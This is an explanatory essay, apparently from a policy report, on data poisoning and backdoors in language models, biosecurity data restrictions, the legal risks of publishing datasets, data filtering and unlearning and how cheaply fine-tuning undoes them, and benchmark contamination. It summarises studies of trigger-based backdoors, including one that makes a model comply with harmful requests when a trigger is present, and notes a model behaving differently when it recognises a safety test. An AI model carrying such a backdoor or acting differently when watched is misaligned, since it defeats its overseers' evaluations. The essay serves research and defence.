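Attackers can use a public dataset to find out which web pages developers train on. This matters most when the publisher distributes links, as LAION does, because a page can change after the publisher has checked it. Whoever controls the page then decides what later users download. The publisher can reduce this risk by including a fingerprint of each item, so that users can discard anything that has changed. If the publisher distributes the text itself, as Ai2 does with Dolma 3, attackers can't alter the official copy by changing a website, but they can still learn which sites the next version is likely to include.

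Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that it was practical to poison data collected from the web. They estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, an earlier Ai2 dataset. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues cite that estimate and show that an attacker may need to poison far less data.

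Researchers, mainly from Anthropic, AISI and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the larger ones got proportionally more training data. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the ordinary ones, meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a particular trigger appeared in its input. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

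Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain share of the data, in which case larger models would be harder to poison. The difference is easy to calculate. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. For the smallest model, trained on 12 billion tokens, that was 0.0035% of the data. If the attacker always needed that share, the number of documents would grow with the dataset:

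| Size of training data | Documents needed at a constant share of 0.0035% | Documents needed at a constant number |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 250 | 250 |
| 260 billion tokens | About 5,400 | 250 |
| 6 trillion tokens, as in Dolma 3 | About 125,000 | 250, if the pattern continues |

If an attack needs the same number of poisoned documents however large the training set is, adding training data gives no protection. It may make the attack easier, because collecting more of the web gives an attacker more places to put the same 250 documents. Those documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's training data. Carlini and colleagues thought an attacker could poison a share of Dolma about 1,700 times larger.

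The last row of the table goes well beyond what Souly and colleagues tested. They used at most 40 tokens of training data per weight, whereas Ai2's 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 was trained on more than 800. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then continued training on clean data. The backdoor slowly weakened, so a very long training run might remove some backdoors.

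A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is also fairly harmless. It could make the model useless to someone whose request contained the trigger, but it doesn't leak secrets or help anyone build a weapon. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during the first round of training. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the tuning that turns a model into an assistant, and they say they haven't demonstrated a complete attack.

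They also tested something closer to a dangerous behaviour, poisoning tuning data to teach an 8-billion-weight Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. But an attacker would first have to get examples into the developer's tuning data, perhaps through an outside contractor, and researchers know less about how feasible that is.

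Keeping the dataset secret doesn't prevent any of these attacks. Anyone can guess that a language model will learn from Wikipedia, and developers of closed models collect much of the same public web. A list of sources mainly saves the attacker some guesswork. Releasing the filtering code as well helps the attacker more, because they can check in advance whether a poisoned document would pass the filters.

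Publishing training data also helps defenders. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model. A developer can inspect its own data privately, but publication lets outsiders inspect it too. If they find poisoned documents, they can warn everyone else who trained on the same dataset.

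People searching the published data would still have trouble finding the poisoned documents. If all the documents in the 260-billion-token dataset were the same length, about one in 620,000 would be poisoned, and someone reading 10,000 at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing one. Software could find gibberish quickly, but it would have more trouble with well-written text that associates a trigger with bad advice. Souly and colleagues also mention an attack in which the planted response never appears in the training data. Finding a backdoor in the finished weights is no easier, unless it is one of the simple kinds that existing detectors can recognise.

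Published data also made this research easier. Souly and colleagues built their poisoned documents from passages in the Pile, and used Pythia's published code and checkpoints to resume its training halfway through. Publishing a fixed copy of a text dataset probably helps defenders at least as much as attackers, but publishing a list of links without fingerprints is harder to justify.

### Should some biological data stay restricted?

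Some datasets are dangerous because of what a model can learn from them. A model trained only on the genomes of viruses can learn what those genomes look like. If the data also includes measurements of how genetic changes affect a virus, the model may learn to predict the effects of changes that nobody has tried. Those predictions could help scientists recognise a dangerous new variant early, but they could also help someone trying to make a virus spread more easily.

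In 2025, biologists held a conference to mark 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where scientists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering. Afterwards, more than 100 researchers called for controls on data to stop people using AI to develop biological weapons. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposes how such controls could work. It sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Data at the lowest level stays open, and each higher level adds conditions for access.

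According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), the proposal would leave most biological data open and protect only a narrow band of data that materially increases the potential for misuse. Axios compares this to how institutions handle sensitive health records. It also overstates the 100 researchers' support by reporting that they endorsed the framework itself. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, which introduces the same five levels, says the researchers endorsed data controls, and presents the levels as a way to help design those controls.

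The best argument for restricting data at the highest level is that publication is hard to reverse. A publisher can't recall measurements of a virus any more than it can recall photographs of students on a campus. A laboratory that turns out to have been too cautious can still publish later. For the same reason, the levels would do much less about data that is already public. Other countries would also have to cooperate, since one open copy abroad would be enough to defeat the restrictions.

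Restricting a dataset is only worthwhile if the data makes a real difference to what a model can do. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering the training data substantially reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. The experiments concerned general knowledge of the subject, though, and a specialised dataset could make a larger or smaller difference. Assessing the marginal risk would involve checking whether someone could get similar predictions from measurements that are already available.

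A serious objection to data access controls is that they could cause delays in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a University of Virginia researcher who thinks highly of the proposal, examines how it would have worked early in the outbreak. Chinese scientists put the new virus's genome online in January 2020, and vaccine developers began working with it within days. Even a quick approval process might have excluded laboratories that nobody had thought to approve in advance. Regulators could exempt outbreak data, but measurements of how a new virus spreads may be exactly what someone planning to misuse the data wants.

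Some researchers already can't get enough data. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, a memo for the American research organisation EBRC, says that US biological data sits in separate collections that don't work together. This slows science and, in Judd's view, weakens national security. He proposes managed access as part of the remedy. A hospital that now shares nothing might well share its data with approved researchers under clear rules. But the same rules would make access harder for scientists who can already download the data they need.

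Another possibility is to leave the data open and monitor models for dangerous abilities. This would be much more convenient for researchers, but by the time anyone noticed such an ability, the data behind it would already be public. For the small amount of data at the highest level, restricting access first seems better, provided someone has the authority to open access quickly in an emergency.

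### Legal claims as a reason for secrecy

Publishing a dataset gives people who object to its contents the evidence they need to complain. *Position* (2026) argues that taking the dataset down afterwards doesn't remove the publisher's liability, because copying a book without permission is infringement as soon as the copy is made, even if the copy is later deleted or filtered out. The paper cites *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US case brought by authors whose books Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries.

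*Position* considers both copying and training to be copyright infringement, but its case is stronger for copying. In June 2025, the judge in *Bartz* ruled that training a model on the books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, and few non-profits that publish data could survive a claim for even $1.5 million.

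Publishing training data also carries legal risk under privacy law. Hong and colleagues explain that the European Union's data protection law covers almost any information about an identifiable person, even if it is already on the web. The laws of California and Oregon exempt publicly available information, which Hong and colleagues think is too generous to people who collect data indiscriminately. Oregon's law also requires consent for using sensitive details and doesn't exempt non-profits, which have published some of the most complete datasets.

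Publishing training data can quickly attract a legal claim, as happened with a collection of fan fiction. *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)*, by a Hugging Face user called nyuuzyou, describes about 12.6 million stories and other works from a non-profit fan archive, with their full text, authors and tags. Hugging Face disabled access to the collection after a copyright notice. Nyuuzyou filed a counterclaim, according to *Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou*, a page on the fan culture wiki Fanlore. Fans were especially worried about the use of Russian and Chinese platforms, which they expected to ignore American notices.

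The writers could object because the uploader had said publicly what was in the collection. If a company had quietly copied the same stories to train a closed model, the writers would probably never have known. To find out, they would have had to test the model's answers, and as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* points out, even a test that shows the model was trained on a work doesn't show that the developer lacked permission to use it.

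Developers understand this advantage. Peng and colleagues looked at online discussions about selling models trained on ImageNet, a large image collection licensed only for non-commercial use. One commenter suspected that many people did so without caring about the legal issues, and said "it's not that easy to prove". This is anecdotal evidence about a few image models, but proof is at least as hard for a language model trained on trillions of tokens.

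Outsiders can't easily tell how much data developers withhold for fear of lawsuits, because a company has little reason to admit that motive and may also want to keep its methods from competitors. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their audit might encourage developers to be less open, though they note that many were already secretive.

404 Media reports that people kept compiling larger datasets of posts from the social network Bluesky, including one of eight million posts, despite doubts about European privacy law. A person using a pseudonym may have little to lose, but a university or an established company has money and a reputation to protect. Legal risk may therefore discourage the publishers most likely to document their data properly and respond to complaints.

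Developers of closed models gain the most from this, and the richest can also pay for licences, or for a settlement if someone finds out what they used. Keeping a dataset secret doesn't give authors or the people in the data any more privacy or control, since the developer can still use their material. A court can order a company to reveal what it trained on, but authors first need enough evidence to bring a case.

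## Does leaving hazardous material out of training make published weights safer?

Anthropic's researchers could remove GLM-5.3's refusals cheaply because the weights still contained the abilities that the refusals blocked. A developer can instead try to keep a model from learning something dangerous by removing documents about it from the training data. Anyone who wants the published model to have that knowledge then needs suitable texts and computing time to teach it. Tse and colleagues consider such filtering one of the most durable defences for open-weight models. But most other safeguards for these models fail quickly, so filtering could rank among the most durable without being very durable itself.

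### How the filter worked

The most detailed test comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. They wanted to remove "proxy" knowledge, meaning facts about virology and laboratory methods that resemble weapons-relevant knowledge but are harmless enough to study openly. Their filter had two stages:

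1. Another language model picked out technical terms from 15,231 papers containing proxy knowledge, and the researchers kept 6,178 terms that were typical of those papers. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data without further checks. About 92% of documents passed this way.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, examined the rest. The researchers removed those it scored above a low threshold.

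The two-stage filter added 0.83% to the calculations needed to train a model, but it took a larger share of processor time. Filtering occupied 80 data-centre processors for a day and a half, or 2,880 processor-hours, about 18% of the processor time needed for one training run. The extra processor time is still modest because a developer can reuse the filtered data for several models.

A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word list flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. Much of this material was harmless. In a test that included ordinary web pages, the word list caught 98% of documents with proxy knowledge, but 56% of the documents it flagged had none.

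Removing that text did little damage to the models' other abilities. On four general tests, the unfiltered model averaged 56.1% and the strictly filtered one 55.5%. A version that used the classifier in the last stage of training scored 57.9%.

Measuring the missing knowledge was harder, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice test. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer choices alone. On the rest, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the strictly filtered one 35%, where guessing would score 25%. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the strictly filtered one 24%, about the same as guessing. The filter reduced what the model knew, but the unfiltered model didn't know much to begin with.

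### How much retraining the models resisted

The researchers then tried to teach the models the withheld subjects by fine-tuning them on scientific papers about them. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, using 305 million tokens. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after processing a batch of text.) Models with safeguards added after training resisted less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

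The main safeguard in that comparison was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activations when it processes hazardous text. Circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering until someone changed the weights. It then wore off quickly, even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on unrelated Wikipedia articles. The filtered models didn't regain the missing knowledge from those articles, so a company that adapts a filtered model for harmless work is unlikely to restore that knowledge by accident.

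Restoring the filtered-out ability is much easier than training a new model. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of what the original training used. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this isn't much, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that someone who already has the right texts could undo the filter for less than $100 of computing. They assume that 10,000 steps would restore the ability completely, which is a stronger claim than O'Brien and colleagues make, but even ten times that cost would deter few people.

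Finding the right texts may be a bigger obstacle. The papers used for fine-tuning came from a project that spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to assemble good material on a real hazard. But they acknowledge that nobody knows how good the material has to be. If a rough collection of papers works nearly as well as a carefully chosen one, the filter gives much less protection.

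### Why a filter may fail

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss found that one implementation of filtering was ineffective, according to Casper and colleagues. They suggest that how well filtering works may depend on how developers do it. Outsiders can't easily work out why filtering failed in a case like this, because developers often don't document how much data they removed or how much computing power they used for filtering.

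Filtering out whole documents may miss hazardous facts that appear in otherwise harmless ones. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from phrases quoted in the English web pages it was trained on. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore tried removing individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology.

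Rathi and Radford's largest models had 1.8 billion weights. When they removed whole documents from the training data, a model of that size predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with a thirtieth of the computing, and when they removed tokens instead, it did only as well as one trained with about a 7,000th. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model has to understand a subject to refuse questions about it, and found that their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did.

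### Viruses and biological models

Developers have also filtered the training data of models that work with genomes or proteins instead of language. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Maiwald and colleagues report that a team including Maiwald later fine-tuned Evo 2 on excluded viral genomes, which improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. No unfiltered Evo 2 existed for comparison, so the study couldn't show how much of the lost ability had returned.

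To measure this, Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with and without viral proteins in the data. The models followed the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, and had between 8 million and 3 billion weights. Larger models are normally better at predicting how mutations affect a protein. Filtering reduced this benefit quite selectively. The filtered models gained only 36% as much from increased size as the unfiltered ones did on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

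The filtering was also cheap to undo. Further training on the missing proteins restored almost all the lost performance, using no more than about $80 of computing even for the largest model. The sequences are mostly public, so they are easy to collect. A filtered language model might be better protected, because its missing data would take more work to assemble.

These results support restricting the most dangerous biological data at its source, as biologists have proposed. The models learned little about a family of viruses unless its proteins were in their training data, so restricting data on a few families could work for those families. But the results varied a lot between families, which the averages don't show. Retroviruses accounted for about three-quarters of the largest model's loss in predicting viral proteins, and two other families showed almost no loss on mutations. The tests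 also measured scientific predictions, which don't translate directly into an ability to cause harm.

### Hazardous text in a prompt

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Their filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. An assistant connected to a search engine might therefore find what its developer left out of its training data.

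O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it without the model. They are right about finding the information, but a novice may still need help understanding a technical paper, and filtering doesn't remove a model's ability to explain one. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using a supplied passage, so it complements filtering. None of the combined defenses the team tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

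The same weakness can be useful for a closed model. A company could leave the hazardous material out of training and keep it in a separate library, open only to requests from trusted users.

### Why facts are easier to leave out than hacking skills

Filtering works best on knowledge that comes from a small, recognisable set of documents. For example, only a few specialised papers may report how a particular mutation affects a virus, and a model is unlikely to work that out from novels and school textbooks. Filtering works less well on general behaviour. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering out toxic text doesn't produce durable safeguards, and that filtering out some very narrow scientific topics doesn't either. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that being abusive or going along with a harmful request doesn't require precise knowledge, so a model can learn to do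 either from almost any text.

Hacking probably falls between these cases. A filter could remove descriptions of particular attacks, but much of hacking is reading code, noticing a mistake and testing what happens. Models learn this from manuals, bug reports and ordinary programs. A page on preventing a memory error also has to explain what causes it. If a developer removed all such pages, the model would probably be worse at writing secure software and at helping defenders find flaws.

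Casper and colleagues treat the overlap between offensive hacking and defensive work as an open question, so it does not amount to a measured failure of filtering. But it is a good reason to expect less from filtering for a model like GLM-5.3 than for one that might help with biological weapons.

### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Developers can also try to remove knowledge after a model has learned it, which is called unlearning. Tse and colleagues report that unlearning tends to hide hazardous knowledge instead of erasing it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading methods. Tamper-resistant training aims to make removing a safeguard take something closer to full retraining. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed this work in 2025 and found that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer could consistently undo existing techniques.

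Newer methods act during the first round of training. In one, the developer concentrates hazardous knowledge in a separate part of the model and deletes that part before publishing the weights. The developer could keep the complete model for approved users. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have demonstrated the method only at small scale.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combine filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they add one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Like Rathi and Radford, they used medicine as the stand-in subject. They then counted how much medical text it took to make each model as good at predicting such text as an unfiltered one. For models with about 1 billion weights, the results were:

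| Method | Tokens of medical text needed |
|---|---|
| Removing documents | 100,000 |
| Removing documents, then unlearning | 150,000 |
| Removing individual tokens | 230,000 |
| Removing documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

Suppression made the filter about 20 times harder to undo, with little damage to the model's general performance. The first row is more worrying, because plain filtering lasted for only 100,000 tokens, compared with up to 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, about 3,000 times as many. However, this study measured how well models predicted medical articles, while *Deep Ignorance* measured how well they answered specialist questions. A model can get better at predicting articles by learning their vocabulary and style, probably much faster than it can learn the facts needed to answer the questions. The models in this study were also smaller. Still, a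 developer can't take the larger figure as a general measure of how long filtering lasts.

It also isn't clear whether filtering is harder to undo in larger models. Maiwald and colleagues found that it was harder to undo in their larger protein models. But in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the number of tokens needed to undo plain filtering fell from 130,000 for the smallest model to 100,000 for the largest.

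### How outsiders can check a filter

People who download a model can test it for hazardous knowledge, but a poor score doesn't show that the developer filtered the data. The developer may have used unlearning, which is easier to reverse than filtering, or the testers may have failed to elicit knowledge the model has. The clearest test is to compare the model with an unfiltered one that is otherwise the same. O'Brien and colleagues published both filtered and unfiltered models, which was reasonable because their models were weaker than others already available. A developer whose unfiltered model was dangerous couldn't publish it without releasing the ability that filtering was meant to prevent.

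If the developer publishes the filtered training data, outsiders can search it for hazardous documents that the filter missed, and there may be many. The main training set for *Deep Ignorance* began with about 410 million documents. If one in 1,000 contained the target knowledge, a filter that caught 98.2% of those would miss about 7,400.

Reading a random sample wouldn't rule this out. If an auditor checks n documents and finds none that are hazardous, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. So even if 10,000 sampled documents were all harmless, the 375 million that the strict filter kept could still include more than 110,000 hazardous ones. Auditors would do better with a targeted search, like the one Thiel used on LAION-5B.

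With the filtering code, outsiders can also test the filter on their own examples, including documents in other languages, to see what it misses. But publishing the code doesn't prove that the developer used it. To check that, outsiders would have to run the code on the original collection and compare the result with the published training data. For *Deep Ignorance*, this would cost about $8,600 at $3 per processor-hour. Even a perfect match wouldn't prove that the developer trained the model only on that data. Repeating the training would be a stronger check, and would cost about $47,000 for one model.

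### Publishing the code but not the removed documents

Publishing the removed documents would show outsiders what the filter took out by mistake, such as ordinary medical advice. But it would also give attackers a ready-made collection for teaching the model what it missed, saving them most of the expense that O'Brien and colleagues hope will be an obstacle.

O'Brien and colleagues published their code, models and source data, but withheld the documents they had removed from the training data as a precaution. Maiwald and colleagues were more cautious, publishing their rules for deciding which proteins to exclude but not their models' weights, the filtered or withheld data, or the fine-tuning code.

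If the source data and the filter are both public, withholding the removed documents protects less, because people can run the filter on the data to find them. LAION had a similar problem when people could compare its old and new datasets to see which items it had removed. This matters little if the removed documents contain only harmless proxy knowledge. But a good filter for a real hazard also helps people find hazardous documents, so a developer whose source data is public should be more reluctant to publish the exact filter.

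| What the developer publishes | What outsiders can check | What it gives a misuser |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics about the filter | Whether the developer's account is plausible | Very little |
| The data it kept | Whether hazardous documents remain | A way to identify the removed documents, if the source data is also public |
| The filtering code | How often the filter makes mistakes | A tool for finding hazardous documents elsewhere |
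| The removed documents | What the filter removed unnecessarily | Material for restoring the ability |

Developers have little excuse for withholding statistics about their filtering. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies said they filtered hazardous material, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they tested the result. A company could report the share of documents removed at each stage, the filter's error rates in different languages, and how much fine-tuning it took to restore the ability. Outsiders would still have to trust these figures unless an approved auditor could inspect the removed documents. But with such figures for gpt-oss, researchers could at least compare its filter with the one in *Deep Ignorance* and investigate why the gpt-oss filter failed.

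## Why does publishing a test set weaken it?

Once a test set is online, its answers can reach a model through training data or through a web search during the test. Either kind of contamination can inflate the score. Someone who checks a filtered model by asking it questions about virology learns little if the model has already seen the answers, and the same is true of tests of mathematics, medicine or hacking.

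### How much a leak adds to a score

Suppose that a share c of the questions has leaked. A model answers the leaked questions correctly at rate m and the rest at rate p, which is its true ability. If the leaked questions are otherwise no easier or harder than the rest, its score is:

score = (1 − c)p + cm

With p = 60%, c = 20% and m = 95%, the score is 48% + 19% = 67%. The leak added 7 points, which is c × (m − p). A competing model that had never seen the questions and could answer 65% of them would rank below this one.

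The same leak would add only 1 point to the score of a model whose true ability was 90%, so leaks can make weak models look closer to strong ones than they are. But models also differ in how much they remember. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites a study of machine translation in which contamination raised scores about 2.5 times as much in models with 8 billion weights as in models with 1 billion.

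Some leaks have little effect on scores. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found that between 1% and 47% of the questions in six multiple-choice tests were contaminated. Models did significantly better on the contaminated questions in two of these tests, ARC and HellaSwag, but contamination made little difference on MMLU, a widely used test of academic and professional knowledge. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* that researchers have paid much less attention to tests where the model has to write its own answer than to multiple-choice tests like these.

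The danger of an inflated score depends on what the test measures. If answers leak from a test of hazardous knowledge, a model will look more dangerous than it is, and its developer may restrict it unnecessarily. A leak is worse when the test measures how well a model refuses harmful requests, because it can make the model look safer than it is.

### Five routes to an inflated score

Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five types, according to what reaches the model and how:

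| Type | What reaches the model | Example | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question itself, even if someone has reworded or translated it | A developer's web crawl collects a page with the test and its answers | Keeping the test out of the training data |
| Derivative | The document the question came from | A private genetics test uses published case reports, which the model learned from | Questions that need several sources to answer |
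| Temporal | The later outcome | A model has to predict which gene causes a disease, but its training data includes the discovery | Questions about things nobody knew when training ended |
| Distributional | The pattern of the question | A new word problem follows a familiar template, and the model fails when someone changes the names or numbers | Scoring the model on altered versions too |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test | A model searching the web finds the answer key | Isolating the model and reading its logs |

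GLM-5.3's recall of open-source code during Irregular's security tests probably belongs in the second row. Irregular could have had this problem even with a secret list of tasks, because the programs were public.

Angulo and colleagues leave out problems in which the model gets no information about the answers, such as when it recognises a published safety test and behaves differently because of it.

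### What a private test set prevents

Angulo and colleagues claim that keeping a test set private prevents only direct contamination. They are right that secrecy doesn't remove case reports from the training data, stop a model from learning what happened after a question was written, or stop it from recognizing a familiar template. Someone who buys a model for a hospital because it did well on a private test could therefore be misled.

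But the claim seems too strong for answers that a model acquires during a test. A model can't find an answer key on the web if nobody has put it there, so secrecy blocks the most common way to acquire answers. Secrecy doesn't help if the answers are in the test environment. For example, the files for a programming task may include a later version of the program with the bug already fixed. Angulo and colleagues cite a study in which models scored lower when they couldn't see these later versions.

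A test maker can also write new questions as well as keep them private. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) describes a test of grammar and translation in 30 languages, with a public leaderboard and a private test set. Professional linguists wrote the grammar questions specially for it, so a model could not have learned the answers from a published exam or article. Writing new questions takes much more work than copying them from existing exams and keeping the file secret.

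Private questions don't always stay private either. Anyone who tests a closed model through its website sends the questions to the developer's servers. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate that people had exposed about 4.7 million items from 263 datasets this way.

### What people report about contamination

To see how often published results address these problems, Angulo and colleagues assembled 41 documents: 12 system cards (developers' reports on their own models), 20 papers about tests and nine reports by outside evaluators. Two coders who hadn't helped design the taxonomy looked at the first capability score in each document. They recorded whether the document fully described, partly described or didn't mention what the testers had done about each type of contamination. They also coded three other items, including how hard the testers had tried to get the model's best performance.

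The coders didn't agree very well. The study measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight items, with a median of 0.21. When one coder coded five documents a second time, their agreement with their own earlier coding was 0.84.

Some of the low values are less bad than they look. The coders gave the same code for derivative contamination 79% of the time, but kappa was zero because almost every code was "absent", so chance would produce about as much agreement. They disagreed more seriously about acquired answers, giving the same code for only 55% of documents. Many of these disagreements were about whether the model could have acquired answers at all.

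One of the study's authors then settled the disputes. After exclusions, 38 documents remained, and only two fully described steps against direct contamination. Acquired answers were possible in 21 documents, one of which fully described steps against them. This last figure is very uncertain, because it could range from 0% to 45% depending on how the disputes were settled. The finding that no document covered all five types is much firmer, since neither coder found a document that fully dealt with derivative contamination.

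The audit checked only what was reported, so a test may have been run carefully even if its document mentions no precautions. A system card can also discuss contamination in connection with a later score, which the coders would have ignored. But Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap using a different method. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a review of medical tests, they judged that 49 of 56 tests didn't address contamination.

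### Canary strings and encryption

A canary string is a long random code that a test maker puts in the test's files. Developers can search their training data for the code and discard any document that contains it. The code can also reveal a leak, because a model that can complete it from the first few characters has almost certainly trained on a file containing it.

Canary strings only work if developers look for them and everyone who copies the test leaves them in. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) found that people had removed the string from Hugging Face copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A blog post that discusses a question and gives the answer is also unlikely to include the string.

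Test makers can also encrypt the files and give people the key. Researchers can still use the test, but a program that collects web pages will store only scrambled text. Test makers can also require people to request access before downloading the files. Both tests have this requirement on Hugging Face, but other users have uploaded unprotected copies. Encryption has the same weakness, since one person can decrypt the files and post them. Han and colleagues also expect more capable models to get past simple encryption on their own.

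These precautions take little effort and probably prevent a lot of accidental contamination. They can't stop a developer who wants to train on the test, and they don't protect questions that were already public when the test maker collected them.

### Searching for copies

Outsiders can't search most models' training data for a test's questions, so they search the web instead and assume developers probably collected what they find there.

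*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, nine from each of its 57 subjects. The researchers put the beginning of each question into a search engine and took the text of the top five results. They flagged a question if that text contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. They flagged 13.8% of the questions overall and 18.1% of those in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

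This is good evidence that many MMLU questions are easy to find online. It doesn't show that any particular model trained on them, or remembered them if it did. The researchers estimate that removing the flagged questions would lower scores in the scientific and technical subjects by about 5.4 points, but this can't be true of the best models. The flagged questions are 18.1% of the questions, so removing them would have that effect only if a model scored about 30 points higher on them than on the others (5.4 ÷ 0.181). A model that scored more than about 76% overall would need to get more than 100% of the flagged questions right.

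Searches also miss a lot. The 2023 contamination report notes that developers may train on private databases or commissioned material that no search engine covers. Exact searches miss reworded questions too, and training on these can raise scores a great deal. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model with 13 billion weights on reworded test questions, and it scored about as well as GPT-4.

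### The shuffled-order test

Another way to detect contamination uses the order of the questions. Test makers usually publish their questions in one file, in an arbitrary order. A model should not assign that order a higher probability than any other unless it trained on the file and learned which question follows which.

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

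1. Join the questions in their published order and calculate the probability that the model gives to the whole text.
2. Shuffle the questions many times and calculate the probability of each shuffled version.
3. Count how many shuffled versions the model finds at least as likely as the original.

If the model has never seen the file, the original is equally likely to come anywhere in the ranking. The chance that it beats all of 100 shuffled versions is 1 in 101, or about 1%. Stronger evidence would need far more shuffling, which takes too much computing. Oren and colleagues therefore split the file into about 50 groups of neighbouring questions and calculate for each group:

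s = log P(published order) − average log P(shuffled orders)

Without contamination, s should average about zero across the groups. If the average is clearly above zero, the model was very probably trained on the file. This version can give overwhelming evidence from a few dozen shuffles of each group.

To see whether it worked, they trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on ordinary text mixed with ten test sets, most of them cut down to about 1,000 questions. The method clearly detected all seven sets included at least ten times but missed all three included once. In further experiments, the limit for reliable detection was around four copies.

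Oren and colleagues then applied the method to several published models, including Llama 2 and Pythia, and eight common tests, and found little sign of contamination. Mistral 7B's result on a set of school science questions was suspicious, but only borderline after allowing for the number of comparisons. They also found mild signs that Llama 2 and Mistral had seen some of MMLU. Given the earlier experiments, they think it unlikely that the models had seen most of these tests more than two to ten times.

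The method's main advantage is that it rarely leads to false accusations against developers, provided the published order was arbitrary. If the questions are numbered or grouped by topic, even a model that has never seen them may assign a higher probability to the original order. Oren and colleagues suspect that at least 14 of MMLU's 57 parts have this problem. They recommend that test makers shuffle their questions before publication and say so.

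Checking whether a model favors the published order of a test's questions can give evidence that it trained on them, but this method is much less useful for clearing a developer of suspicion. It can't detect contamination through reworded questions or source documents, and it would miss a developer who shuffled the questions before training on them. It also needs the model's probabilities, which many companies don't reveal. Even a clear positive result doesn't show how many points the leak added to the model's score.

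### New questions and altered ones

To measure how much contamination may have raised a model's score, researchers can write new questions of the same kind and see whether the model does worse on them. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a new set of problems meant to match GSM8k, a popular public test of school arithmetic. The largest gap was 8 points, for Yi-6B-Chat, which scored 43.7% on the old test and 35.7% on the new one. That gap is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap was 5.4 points for Meta's Llama 3 8B and 6.2 points for the version tuned as an assistant.

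Even a clear gap doesn't show how many questions leaked. If Yi-6B-Chat got 95% of the leaked questions right, the formula implies that about 13% of the test had leaked. If it got only 60% of them right, the figure would be 33%. The gap could also exist without any leak, if the model was trained on very similar questions or the new problems were slightly harder.

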